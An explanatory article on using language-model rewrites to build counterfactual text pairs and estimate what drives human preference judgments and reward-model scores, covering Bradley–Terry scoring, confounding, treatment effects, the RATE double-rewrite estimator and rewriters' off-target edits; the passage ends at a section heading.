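# Using Generated Counterfactual Text Pairs to Find What Drives Human Preference Judgments

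## What would it mean to find what drives a preference judgment?

A preference judgment is a statement that one text is better than another. Companies that build AI chat systems collect very large numbers of these judgments by asking people to read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The record contains the choice but no reason for it. The reason matters because developers train their systems to produce more of whatever people pick. Training could push a system towards accuracy or towards length, depending on which people favor, and the records could look much the same in both cases.

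One way to find the reason for a preference judgment is to have a language model rewrite a response so that one property changes and the rest stays the same, then check whether people choose differently. The two texts form a counterfactual pair, also called a minimal pair. What people's choices can prove depends on what "the reason" means. Researchers usually take it to mean a causal effect, and much of the difficulty comes from that definition.

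### Where preference data come from and what they are for

On the public website Arena, for example, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and later votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. On 18 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard listed 422 models, based on 9,191,536 votes (Arena, 2026). *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code the site released when it was called LMArena, can compute a leaderboard from three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner.

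Developers also use preference data for training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow users' requests. Second, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Annotators sometimes grade how strongly they prefer one response, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert notes that most developers keep only which response they preferred.

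Rankings and reward models usually rest on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks response A over response B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to both responses changes no probability, because only the difference between scores matters. The absolute level of a score therefore can't be inferred from choices, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out. Arena fits one score per AI model instead of one per response, and rescales the results to resemble chess ratings.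 On 18 November the leader had 1,526 points and the runner-up 1,521, a gap that corresponds to the leader winning less than 51% of their encounters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and who is judging makes no difference. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. But even if all four held, the formula would not show why a judge preferred a response, because it scores each response as a whole. A high score might come from a response's accuracy, its length or its tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a judge may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

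### A correlation with no effect behind it

Sorting responses by some property and comparing their scores is the obvious way to look for judges' reasons, but it can badly mislead us. Suppose judges care only about accuracy, and give accurate answers 7 points and inaccurate ones 5. Half the answers are accurate, and 80% of those are long, compared with 20% of the inaccurate ones.

| | Long answers | Short answers |
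|---|---|---|
| Accurate (7 points) | 40% of all answers | 10% of all answers |
| Inaccurate (5 points) | 10% of all answers | 40% of all answers |
| Average score | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Length has no effect on the scores by construction, but comparing the averages would suggest that it adds 1.2 points. The same mistake can occur with choices. If the scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula and each judge compares a random long answer with a random short one, the long answer wins about 73% of the time, but it wins only half the time among pairs of equal accuracy.

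More data would not help, because the 1.2-point gap between these answers is real. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) make the same point about reward models in *RATE*. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing average scores for positive and negative texts measures the effect of typos along with that of sentiment. The comparison can then show a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that does not respond to sentiment.

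Accuracy is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the example of smoking and life expectancy. Occupation may affect both whether people smoke and how long they live, so a plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with that of occupation. Asking the judges for their reasons doesn't solve this problem either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the reasons people give follow the qualities they perceive in a response more closely than its measurable features.

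### The average treatment effect

The analyst in the example wanted to know how an answer's score would change if the same answer were longer. The potential outcomes framework, a standard way of defining causal effects in statistics, makes this question precise. It compares two versions of one response that are identical except that one has the target attribute (the property whose effect is in question) and the other lacks it. For a given judge, the attribute's effect on that response's score is the difference between the scores the judge would give the two versions.

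Ordinary data never contain both scores, because whoever wrote the response wrote it one way. Keith and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge of causal inference: nobody can observe the same person's lifespan both as a smoker and as a non-smoker. Researchers therefore aim for an average. Write $Y(1)$ for the version of a response with the attribute, $Y(0)$ for the version without it, and $S$ for the judge's score. The average treatment effect is

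$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[S(Y(1)) - S(Y(0))\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the prompts and responses under study. Reber and colleagues define the effect of an attribute on a reward model this way, with the reward as the score. The definition carries over to a human judge, whose "score" can be a rating or the chance of picking the response over a given rival.

Two narrower averages use the same difference. The average treatment effect on the treated covers only responses that have the attribute and measures how much they would lose without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated measures how much the remaining responses would gain from having it. The two can differ a lot because an attribute may help some responses and harm others, and writers do not choose attributes at random.

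Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hedging with a phrase such as "the evidence is mixed" adds one point to an answer when the question is open and subtracts one point when it is settled. Open and settled questions are equally common, and writers hedge in 80% of answers to open questions and 20% of answers to settled ones. Among the answers that hedge, four in five gain a point from it and one in five loses a point, so the effect on the treated is +0.6. Among the answers that do not hedge, one in five would gain a point from hedging and four in five would lose one, so the effect on the untreated is −0.6. The average treatment effect across all answers is zero, which doesn't help a developer decide whether to strip hedges out of a chatbot's answers. That developer needs the effect on the treated, while one who is thinking of adding hedges needs the effect on the untreated.

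This kind of dependence on context is probably normal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should ideally be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so cutting fifty words could improve the summary but damage the creative piece.

A similarly named line of research, on "counterfactual explanations", answers a different question. It starts from a single decision and searches for the smallest edit that would reverse it. For a response that narrowly lost, that might be correcting one date. The result can be informative about that decision, but it does not measure how much any attribute matters in general. The search picks edits because they flip the outcome, and it may pick a different kind of edit for each pair. It also misses effects that do not flip the outcome, even large ones. For example, an attribute might lower a response's chance of winning from 90% to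 60%, but the response would still be the favourite. Reber and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly. They fix the attribute beforehand and average its effect over many pairs, and here "drives" refers to that average effect.

### Comparing different texts fairly

Without both versions of each response, an analyst has to compare responses that have the attribute with different responses that lack it. This comparison is fair if two conditions hold.

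Ignorability means that the analyst has taken account of every confounder. Among responses that match on everything measured, knowing whether a response has the attribute must not help predict how judges would have scored it with or without the attribute. In the length example, measuring accuracy is enough. Accurate answers average 7 and inaccurate ones average 5, whether they are long or short, so the false effect of length disappears when answers of equal accuracy are compared. Nothing in the data would show an analyst who had not thought of accuracy that a confounder was missing.

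Overlap means that responses alike in all other respects occur both with and without the attribute. The example satisfies this too, since a fifth of the accurate answers are short. If every accurate answer were long and every inaccurate one short, judges who care only about accuracy would give the same scores as judges who care only about length, and no statistical adjustment could tell the two groups apart. Real attributes come close to this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because a complete answer usually has to be fairly long.

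They also measured how weak overlap affects reward models. They took a public dataset that rates each response for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated artificial preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. Then they trained reward models on subsets in which the two ratings were more or less strongly correlated. On new examples with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the two ratings conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, well within the range where this problem occurs. No human judges took part, so the experiment shows how reward models learn from correlated ratings but doesn't measure what people prefer.

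The two conditions also work against each other. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, consider product reviews in which the attribute of interest is positive sentiment. Ignorability requires a detailed description of each review, including the kind of product, because films and books may differ both in how often people buy them and in how often they get good reviews. But a description detailed enough to include the words "loved" and "hated" also reveals the sentiment. No positive review then has a negative counterpart with the same description, so overlap fails.

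Confounding can come from the people who judge as well as from the texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and happen to like jargon. Pooling their votes with everyone else's would make jargon look more popular with the general public than it is. This can happen wherever users write the prompts and then judge the answers, as they do on Arena.

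### The effect of a text and the effect of an attribute

Randomly assigning texts to judges removes the confounding that comes from differences between judges. It spreads experts and laypeople evenly over the texts, so a difference in average scores is the causal effect of reading one text instead of another. When a judge sees both texts side by side, the left-right order should also be random, since people may favour one position. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard, and it is the best way to remove this confounding.

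Random assignment does much less to isolate the effect of an attribute such as length. Suppose we repeated the comparison of long and short answers as an experiment, assigning each judge an answer at random. The long answers would still score 6.6 and the short ones 5.4. The 1.2-point difference would now be a causal effect of giving judges those long answers instead of the short ones, but length would still contribute nothing to it. Random assignment breaks the link between texts and judges, but length and accuracy remain linked because both are properties of the texts themselves.

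Social scientists faced this problem in experiments on political candidates. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of a candidate description that does or does not mention military service. Either version can be written in many ways, and each wording brings other content with it. Researchers want to know the effect of a latent attribute, but they cannot set it directly and can usually randomize only the whole text. They need an additional assumption to infer the attribute's effect from the text's effect.

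*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists five such assumptions for one method, including random assignment. Each judge's response must depend only on the text that judge received. Whatever else influences the judge must be unrelated to the attributes under study. Every attribute must have some chance of occurring whatever the rest of the text is like, and no two attributes may always occur together. The length example violates the assumption about other influences, because accuracy affects the scores and is related to length.

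*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, holds that even after random assignment, one must assume that readers' hidden traits, such as ideology or taste, do not confound the result. This seems too strict for the effect of a whole text, since random assignment balances those traits. But the concern is fair when an attribute depends partly on the reader's perception. If irritable people tend both to find a reply curt and to give low scores, perceived curtness will correlate with low scores even if the wording made no difference to anyone.

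A counterfactual pair consists of a text and an edited copy, and it is meant to satisfy the extra assumptions by changing only the target attribute. Suppose a language model lengthens an answer and judges prefer the longer version. If the order was randomized and there were enough judges, we can safely conclude that they prefer this particular text to the original. Whether they prefer it for its length depends on what the added sentences contain. If those sentences include two new facts and a friendlier closing line, the judges could prefer the longer version for its length, the facts, or the closing line.

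## How are the pairs generated, and how is an effect computed from them?

To measure an attribute's effect with counterfactual pairs, researchers need a second version of each text and a formula for computing the effect from the judges' scores. Human editors used to write the second version, but now a language model, called the rewriter, usually does. Rewriters are cheap, but they tend to make off-target changes, such as correcting the spelling while changing the tone. The formula determines how much these changes affect the result.

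### Writing the second text

Around 2020, researchers training text classifiers paid crowd workers to revise film reviews just enough to turn a positive review negative, or the reverse. They added the revised reviews to the training data so that a classifier would learn which words carry sentiment. This technique is called counterfactually augmented data. CEBaB, a dataset from 2022, used human edits to measure effects instead. As Reber and colleagues describe it, people edited restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the ambiance, changed from good to bad, and researchers could then measure how much that aspect changed a neural network's prediction of the overall sentiment.

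Human editing is hard to scale. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews, and then rewrite the rewrites, for about $60. They used a one-line instruction: "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else." {W} is the desired state, such as "positive sentiment". One reviewer admits to giving a film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness and calls it "without a doubt the worst movie". GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" and left the 2 in place. The edit is small, as instructed, but the review now contradicts itself.

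Finding a good instruction takes trial and error. When a text was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so the researchers added a sentence telling it not to answer. The attribute also doesn't clearly apply to some texts. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes described them as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". The instruction also determines what the study measures. A request to make a response "more helpful" leaves the meaning of helpfulness up to the rewriter, while a request to make it more helpful by adding relevant information measures something closer to informativeness.

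Some newer instructions are much stricter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells the rewriter to edit only the clause that states the attribute, to add no new facts about the people described, and to look for contradictions afterwards. To change the gender in "Person 1 is a gay man", it should write "gay woman" and leave the sexual orientation alone. This works when one clause states the attribute, but warmth or formality usually runs through a whole response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats all model rewrites as approximations, on the grounds that generating the ideal counterfactual of a text is intractable. (Researchers can also steer a model's internal features while it writes, a technique that belongs with the statistical methods discussed later.)

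Another approach is to show the rewriter where to edit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start with two responses to the same prompt that a reward model scored differently, and with a possible reason for the gap, such as that one response answers the question before giving any context. The procedure then has four steps:

1. A language model reads each response separately and copies out short passages that show the behavior.
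2. The researchers drop the proposed reason unless the behavior is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other.
3. The rewriter uses the passages as anchors. It adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, with instructions to preserve everything else, including length, style and errors.
4. The reward model scores the edited responses. The reason passes if adding the behavior raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

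He et al. used 50 pairs of responses to compare this method with random edits and with a direct instruction to add or remove the behavior. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded the rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they made the intended change and preserved the rest.

| Rewriting method | Adding: GPT-5-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | Removing: GPT-5-mini / GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by evidence | 9.60 / 9.49 | 9.32 / 9.19 |
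| Direct instruction | 9.38 / 9.44 | 7.97 / 8.43 |
| Random edit | 3.17 / 3.33 | 1.82 / 4.21 |

The passages barely helped with adding a behavior but improved removal by about a point, plausibly because an editor has to find a behavior to remove it but can add one anywhere. Some of the gain may come from step 2, which drops the unclear cases. The random edits were bound to score badly because the rewriter didn't know which behavior to change. The grades may also be unreliable, since GPT-5-mini graded its own rewrites and no humans graded them.

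An edit that seems to change only one attribute can also change another. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response suggested that cattle have wings before concluding that they can't fly. To make it more direct, the rewriter added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose 2.7 points, from 0.30 to 3.03. But that sentence also added a plain, correct statement to a muddled answer. The higher-scoring response already opened with the correct answer, so the rewriter moved it to the end to make the response less direct, and the reward fell 1.3 points, from 7.06 to 5.75. The 1.3-point change is probably closer to the effect of directness, since that edit left the facts nearly unchanged.

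### Three estimates from the same texts

Let $y_i$ be a text and $S(y_i)$ its score, and let $w_i$ equal 1 if the text has the target attribute and 0 if it does not. There are $n_1$ texts with the attribute and $n_0$ without it. The simplest estimate is the difference between the two groups' average scores, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimator:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} S(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} S(y_i)$$

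This is the comparison that made length look valuable to judges who cared only about accuracy. The single-rewrite estimator compares each text with its own rewrite instead. Writing $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the rewriter's version of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$, the effect for one text is

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} S(y_i) - S(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ S(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - S(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

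RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, asks the rewriter to change the attribute back again and compares the rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} S(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - S(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ S(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - S(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The original text's score is no longer used. For both rewriting methods, averaging over the texts that originally had the attribute estimates the effect on the treated, averaging over the others estimates the effect on the untreated, and averaging over all of them estimates the average treatment effect.

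An invented example shows why the second rewrite matters. Suppose a text with neither the attribute nor typos scores 6, the attribute adds 0.5 points, and typos subtract 2. Only the texts with the attribute contain typos, and the rewriter fixes typos whenever it edits a text.

| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that begins with the attribute | 4.5 (attribute, typos) | 6.0 (neither) | 6.5 (attribute only) |
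| Text that begins without it | 6.0 (neither) | 6.5 (attribute only) | 6.0 (neither) |

The naive estimate is 4.5 − 6.0 = −1.5. For texts that begin with the attribute, the single rewrite also gives −1.5, because the rewriter proofread the text while removing the attribute. The double rewrite gives 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5, which is correct. For texts that begin without the attribute, the rewriter had nothing to proofread, so both methods give 0.5. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the single rewrite averages −0.5, which still has the wrong sign.

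The single rewrite fails here because the typos are unevenly distributed. If both groups had typos, proofreading would make the attribute look 2 points too harmful in one group and 2 points too helpful in the other, and the average over equal groups would be right. RewardExplainer also compares originals with single rewrites, but editing in both directions gives it some protection. If every rewrite improved the score by 2 points, both adding and removing a worthless behavior would raise it, so the proposed reason would fail the test. But a behavior with a real effect of 0.5 points would also fail.

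### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a text into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and features $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. The rewriter can make errors, even large ones, as long as they don't depend on the direction. The second assumption is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the accidental features and one for everything else:

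$$S = S_{W,Z}(W, Z) + S_{\xi}(\xi)$$

Take a text that begins with the attribute. The first rewrite removes the attribute and leaves the accidental features in some state $\xi'$. The second rewrite restores the attribute and leaves them in state $\xi''$. The expected difference between the two scores is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = S_{W,Z}(1, Z) - S_{W,Z}(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[S_{\xi}(\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\xi}(\xi')]$$

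Under the first assumption, the last two terms are equal and cancel. Under the second, the remainder is the attribute's effect in the original text, with its typos left in. The estimate from a single pair can still be far off, because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are separate draws, but the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem only as proof that the method can work, since there was no prior reason to expect a correct answer from imperfect rewrites.

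The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds something else along with the attribute. Suppose that in the typo example the rewriter also pads the text whenever it adds the attribute, and deletes the padding when it removes the attribute. If the padding raises the score by 0.3 points, the double rewrite gives an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the rewriter leaves the padding in when it removes the attribute, texts that began with the attribute still give 0.8, but the others give the correct 0.5 because both of their versions are padded. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the attribute adds all 0.8 points or adds 0.5 while padding adds the other 0.3. Some attributes may be inseparable, even in principle, from what the rewriter adds with them.

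The assumption also requires the second rewrite to leave a text in the same condition as the first did. Typo correction meets this requirement because one pass leaves nothing to fix, but gradual polishing violates it. If each pass adds polish worth 0.2 points, RATE overstates the effect by 0.2 points for texts that began with the attribute, because the version with the attribute has had an extra pass, and understates it by 0.2 points for the others. The two errors cancel when averaged over groups of equal size, but they distort the separate effects on the treated and the untreated, which are often what a developer needs.

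The second assumption fails if the attribute's effect depends on the features that the rewriter changes. For example, readers might like a joke in a casual reply but find it irritating in a formal one. If rewriting makes every reply more formal, RATE measures the joke's effect only in formal replies.

### How RATE did in tests

In their main test, Reber and colleagues estimated how starting with a vowel, which should have no effect, changes a film review's score from a public reward model called FsfairX. They added typos only to the reviews that begin with a vowel. One review, which began with "It" and had about a third of its words misspelled, including the actors' names, scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite dropped the "It" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. For this review, the estimated effect of starting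 with a vowel is −2 points with the single rewrite and zero with the double rewrite. Across the dataset, as the share of misspelled words increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE's double-rewrite estimates stayed close to zero.

The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose scores should hardly depend on a review's length. It used eleven datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly as length and sentiment became more correlated. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not change. A third test varied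 the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 chatbot responses. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect grew with the correlation, and RATE's estimate was the most stable of the three.

RATE clearly beats a comparison of averages in these tests, but none of them checks whether it gets the size of a real effect right. The first two check only whether RATE finds no effect where there is none, and the third has no known correct answer. The length test was also easy, because a sentiment classifier mostly ignores the facts and explanations that a rewriter may add when it lengthens a review. With a judge who valued those additions, the padding problem could distort the estimated effect of length.

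On real reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, the new model reduced length bias less than it had appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complexity. These conclusions depend on RATE's assumptions, since nobody knows the true effects for these models.

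The two methods can give different estimates for the same text. One informal list of the advantages of solid-state drives had a reward of 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version had a reward of 0.174, and the version it then shortened had a reward of 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with the single rewrite and only 0.010 with the double rewrite. Tidier spelling and layout account for some of the gap. But the shortened list still explains points that the original only named, so the second rewrite did not remove all the added length. RATE therefore probably understates the effect for this text.

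The double rewrite also helps when the data contain labeling errors. One reply called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but was labeled negative. Rewriting the reply to be positive changed the reward by only 0.002, because it was already positive. The second rewrite, which described the soup as disappointing, changed the reward by 0.052.

### Off-target change in newer models

The RATE tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and rewriters have improved a lot since. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles a double rewrite. Models were given real documents from 52 professional fields and asked to make a substantial edit and then reverse it, and the experiment measured how much of the original came back. After one round trip, GPT-4o recovered 46%, compared with 94% for GPT 5.4 and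 Claude 4.6 Opus and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tasks were harder than rewriting a chatbot's reply, because the documents ran to thousands of words and came with irrelevant files. But the damage accumulated with further passes, and after a second round trip the three newer models had fallen to between 89% and 94%.

Newer models also make larger edits than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied this by planting small bugs in computer code, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. On average, working repairs changed an extra 19.5% of the code's tokens (its keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks). Asking the models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced this to 13.1%. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's excess changes from 29.9% to 15.9% at its high reasoning setting. Without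 the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 made less than a quarter of the excess changes that GPT-5.5 did.

There is no known smallest edit for prose, but a model's edits can be compared with a person's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) does this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The models gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku revised the first drafts. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked only to fix the grammar, claude-haiku changed one sentence from saying that the benefits of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks to saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.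 The models usually received the expert feedback too, which may have encouraged larger changes.

The three models' revisions all made the essays more impersonal, more formal and more emotional. This is less of a problem for RATE, because a change that the rewriter makes every time, whichever way it is moving the attribute, cancels in the double rewrite, but the change remains when a study compares human-written originals with single rewrites.

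Changes that depend on the direction are a greater threat to RATE, and Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) found some in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to adjust a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured all four with fixed formulas. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. This is the padding problem with real attributes, and an estimate of the effect of reading difficulty from such pairs would include some of the effect of formality.

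In Chang and colleagues' tests, generating several rewrites and keeping the best one reduced unwanted changes more than telling the model to change nothing else, which did not solve the problem. They scored unwanted change from 0, for none, to 1, when all the movement is in unwanted directions. The best model's median on a single attempt was 0.72, while a much smaller model reached 0.67 when the researchers kept the best of four attempts. Most requests named three attributes at once, so these scores also count changes to the right attributes in the wrong proportions. Judging rewrites only by how little they change can be misleading, because a model may simply copy the original. In a simpler version of the task, the smaller model did this word for word in 13% of cases. Such a pair has no off-target changes, but it has no target change either, so it pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

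### People's ratings of rewritten text

These side effects matter more because, as two studies suggest, readers like what a rewriting pass does to a text. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve popular Reddit replies to 25 people who wanted help with self-discipline. They told the model to make small local edits that preserved the writer's voice, but the average reply grew from 113 words to 317. Forty-nine raters with jobs such as teaching, counseling and personnel work gave the edited replies higher scores for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and tailoring than the unedited replies had received earlier.

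That last comparison is weak because different raters scored the unedited replies in an earlier study, next to different competitors. Kumar and colleagues advise against testing it formally. The second study offers a firmer comparison because the same raters judged two model-edited versions of the Reddit replies. They ranked the versions edited under guidance from human feedback, which averaged 120 words, last of four kinds of advice. They ranked the longer versions first. The two versions differ in content as well as length, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

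Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, showed readers the original and the rewrite together. They had GPT-3.5-turbo improve paragraphs from 2022 research papers on language processing, using requests that scientists commonly make, such as "Improve the following". Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs, and two of them judged each pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favored the rewrite by 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. Its 0.08 advantage for trustworthiness could be chance. These numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rewrite, because the prompts asked for improvement and Miletić and Falk picked pairs with large differences.

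The rewriter was not told to change only one attribute in either study, so neither measures the bias in a real experiment with counterfactual pairs. But together with the evidence that models polish texts when asked for minimal edits, the studies make it hard to trust a comparison of human-written originals with single rewrites. The problem may be smaller when a model also wrote the originals, as is common in preference data. In Kumar and colleagues' study, editing seemed to improve advice written by GPT-4o very little, although that comparison relies on the same earlier ratings.

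### When the outcome is a human choice

Human judges, like reward models, can compare a rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, collected human choices on pairs made with RATE's protocol. In the typo example, if the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a judge would pick the original, which has the attribute, over its first rewrite only 18% of the time. Between the two rewrites, the judge would pick the one with the attribute 62% of the time, the correct rate for an attribute worth 0.5 points.

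That calculation assumes that both rewrites leave the text in exactly the same condition. Usually one version of a pair will happen to come out better than the other for reasons unrelated to the attribute. With reward scores these differences average out over many pairs. They do not average out with choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula bends. If the attribute is worth $a$ and the accidental difference within a pair is $\varepsilon$, the share of judges who choose the version with the attribute is

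$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \varepsilon)}}\right]$$

Suppose the attribute is worth 1 point, so the version with it wins 73% of the time when the pair differs in nothing else. Suppose also that accidental differences favor that version by 2 points in half the pairs and count against it by 2 points in the other half. It then wins 95% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second. The average is 61%, because the gain of 22 percentage points in the first half is smaller than the loss of 46 in the second. If the accidental differences instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average is about 65%. An analyst who converted 65% back into points would conclude that the attribute is worth about 0.6 points.

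These symmetrical errors can't reverse the direction of an effect, since they only pull the result towards 50%, but they can change which of two attributes looks more important. An attribute worth 0.7 points that the rewriter edits cleanly would win 67% of the time and appear to matter more than the attribute worth 1. Collecting more pairs or votes doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 65%. Reber and colleagues say their results extend easily to reward models that output a relative preference between two responses, which is true if the output is a difference in scores but not if it is a probability or a choice.

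One remedy is to have judges rate each version on a numerical scale. Errors then cancel as they do with reward scores, provided that the ratings are roughly additive and don't cluster at the ends of the scale. Another is to collect several choices on every pair and fit a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for each pair. If judges agree within pairs but the winner changes from pair to pair, the pairs differ by more than chance, and the model can estimate this variation and correct for it. The estimate doesn't show whether the variation comes from unintended changes made by the rewriter or from an attribute that helps some responses and harms others.

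## Can one attribute be changed while the rest of the text stays the same?

Rewriting a text twice cancels the changes that a rewriter makes in both directions, but not those that appear when the target attribute is added and disappear when it is removed. A better rewriter would avoid some of these changes, but others are unavoidable because the attribute can't be changed without them. Both kinds are called entanglement, and the right response depends on what links the attributes.

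### Definitions, causes and habits

Some attributes are linked by definition. Suppose a rewriter makes "The museum opens in the morning" more detailed by writing "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Sundays." The new sentence contains more claims because that is what more detail means here. No rewriter could therefore isolate the effect of detail with the number of claims held fixed, and the researcher has to redefine the attribute. The researcher could instead measure the effect of adding a single relevant claim, or of replacing a rough figure with an exact one, which makes an existing claim more precise without adding another.

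Other links between attributes are causal. For example, adding the caveat "unless you have kidney disease, in which case ask a doctor first" to "Take ibuprofen with food" makes the advice twelve words longer. The writer could cut something else to keep the answer the same length, so the researcher must decide whether to count the extra length as part of the caveat's effect.

A third kind of link between attributes comes only from the rewriter's habits. A model asked for a warmer version of "Reinitialize the router and wait until the indicator turns green" might write "Don't worry, this happens to everyone! Just turn the router off and on and wait for the green light." The new version is warmer but also simpler. The rewriter could have added the reassurance and kept the original sentence, so the remedy is a stricter instruction or a different rewriter.

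The habit of making text easier to read while making it warmer seems to be common. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had GPT-5.4 advise 407 people about a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, in a warm or a neutral tone. The warm answers used greetings, praise and emojis. When the advice was not tailored to the reader's background, warm and neutral answers both averaged about 98 words, but the warm ones scored 33.9 on the Flesch reading ease scale and the neutral ones 26.4 (higher means easier). The stock greetings are easy to read and probably account for some of the gap, but the bullet points in the body of the warm answers were also easier to read. GPT-5.4 worded its replies to people's questions from a template and a fixed set of pre-written arguments, rather than rewriting finished answers. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) is closer to a test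 of rewriting. In that study, language models rephrased physicians' answers, making them both easier to read and more caring. In one collection, the share of answers classed as caring rose from 33% to 92% when Mixtral rephrased them.

When a rewriter makes router instructions warmer and also simplifies them, it is not always obvious whether the simpler wording adds to the warmth. Plain words may themselves feel friendly, or the rewriter may simplify out of habit. One way to find out is to ask for a warm version that keeps the technical vocabulary. If readers find it just as warm, the warmth did not depend on the simpler wording.

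### Total effects and controlled direct effects

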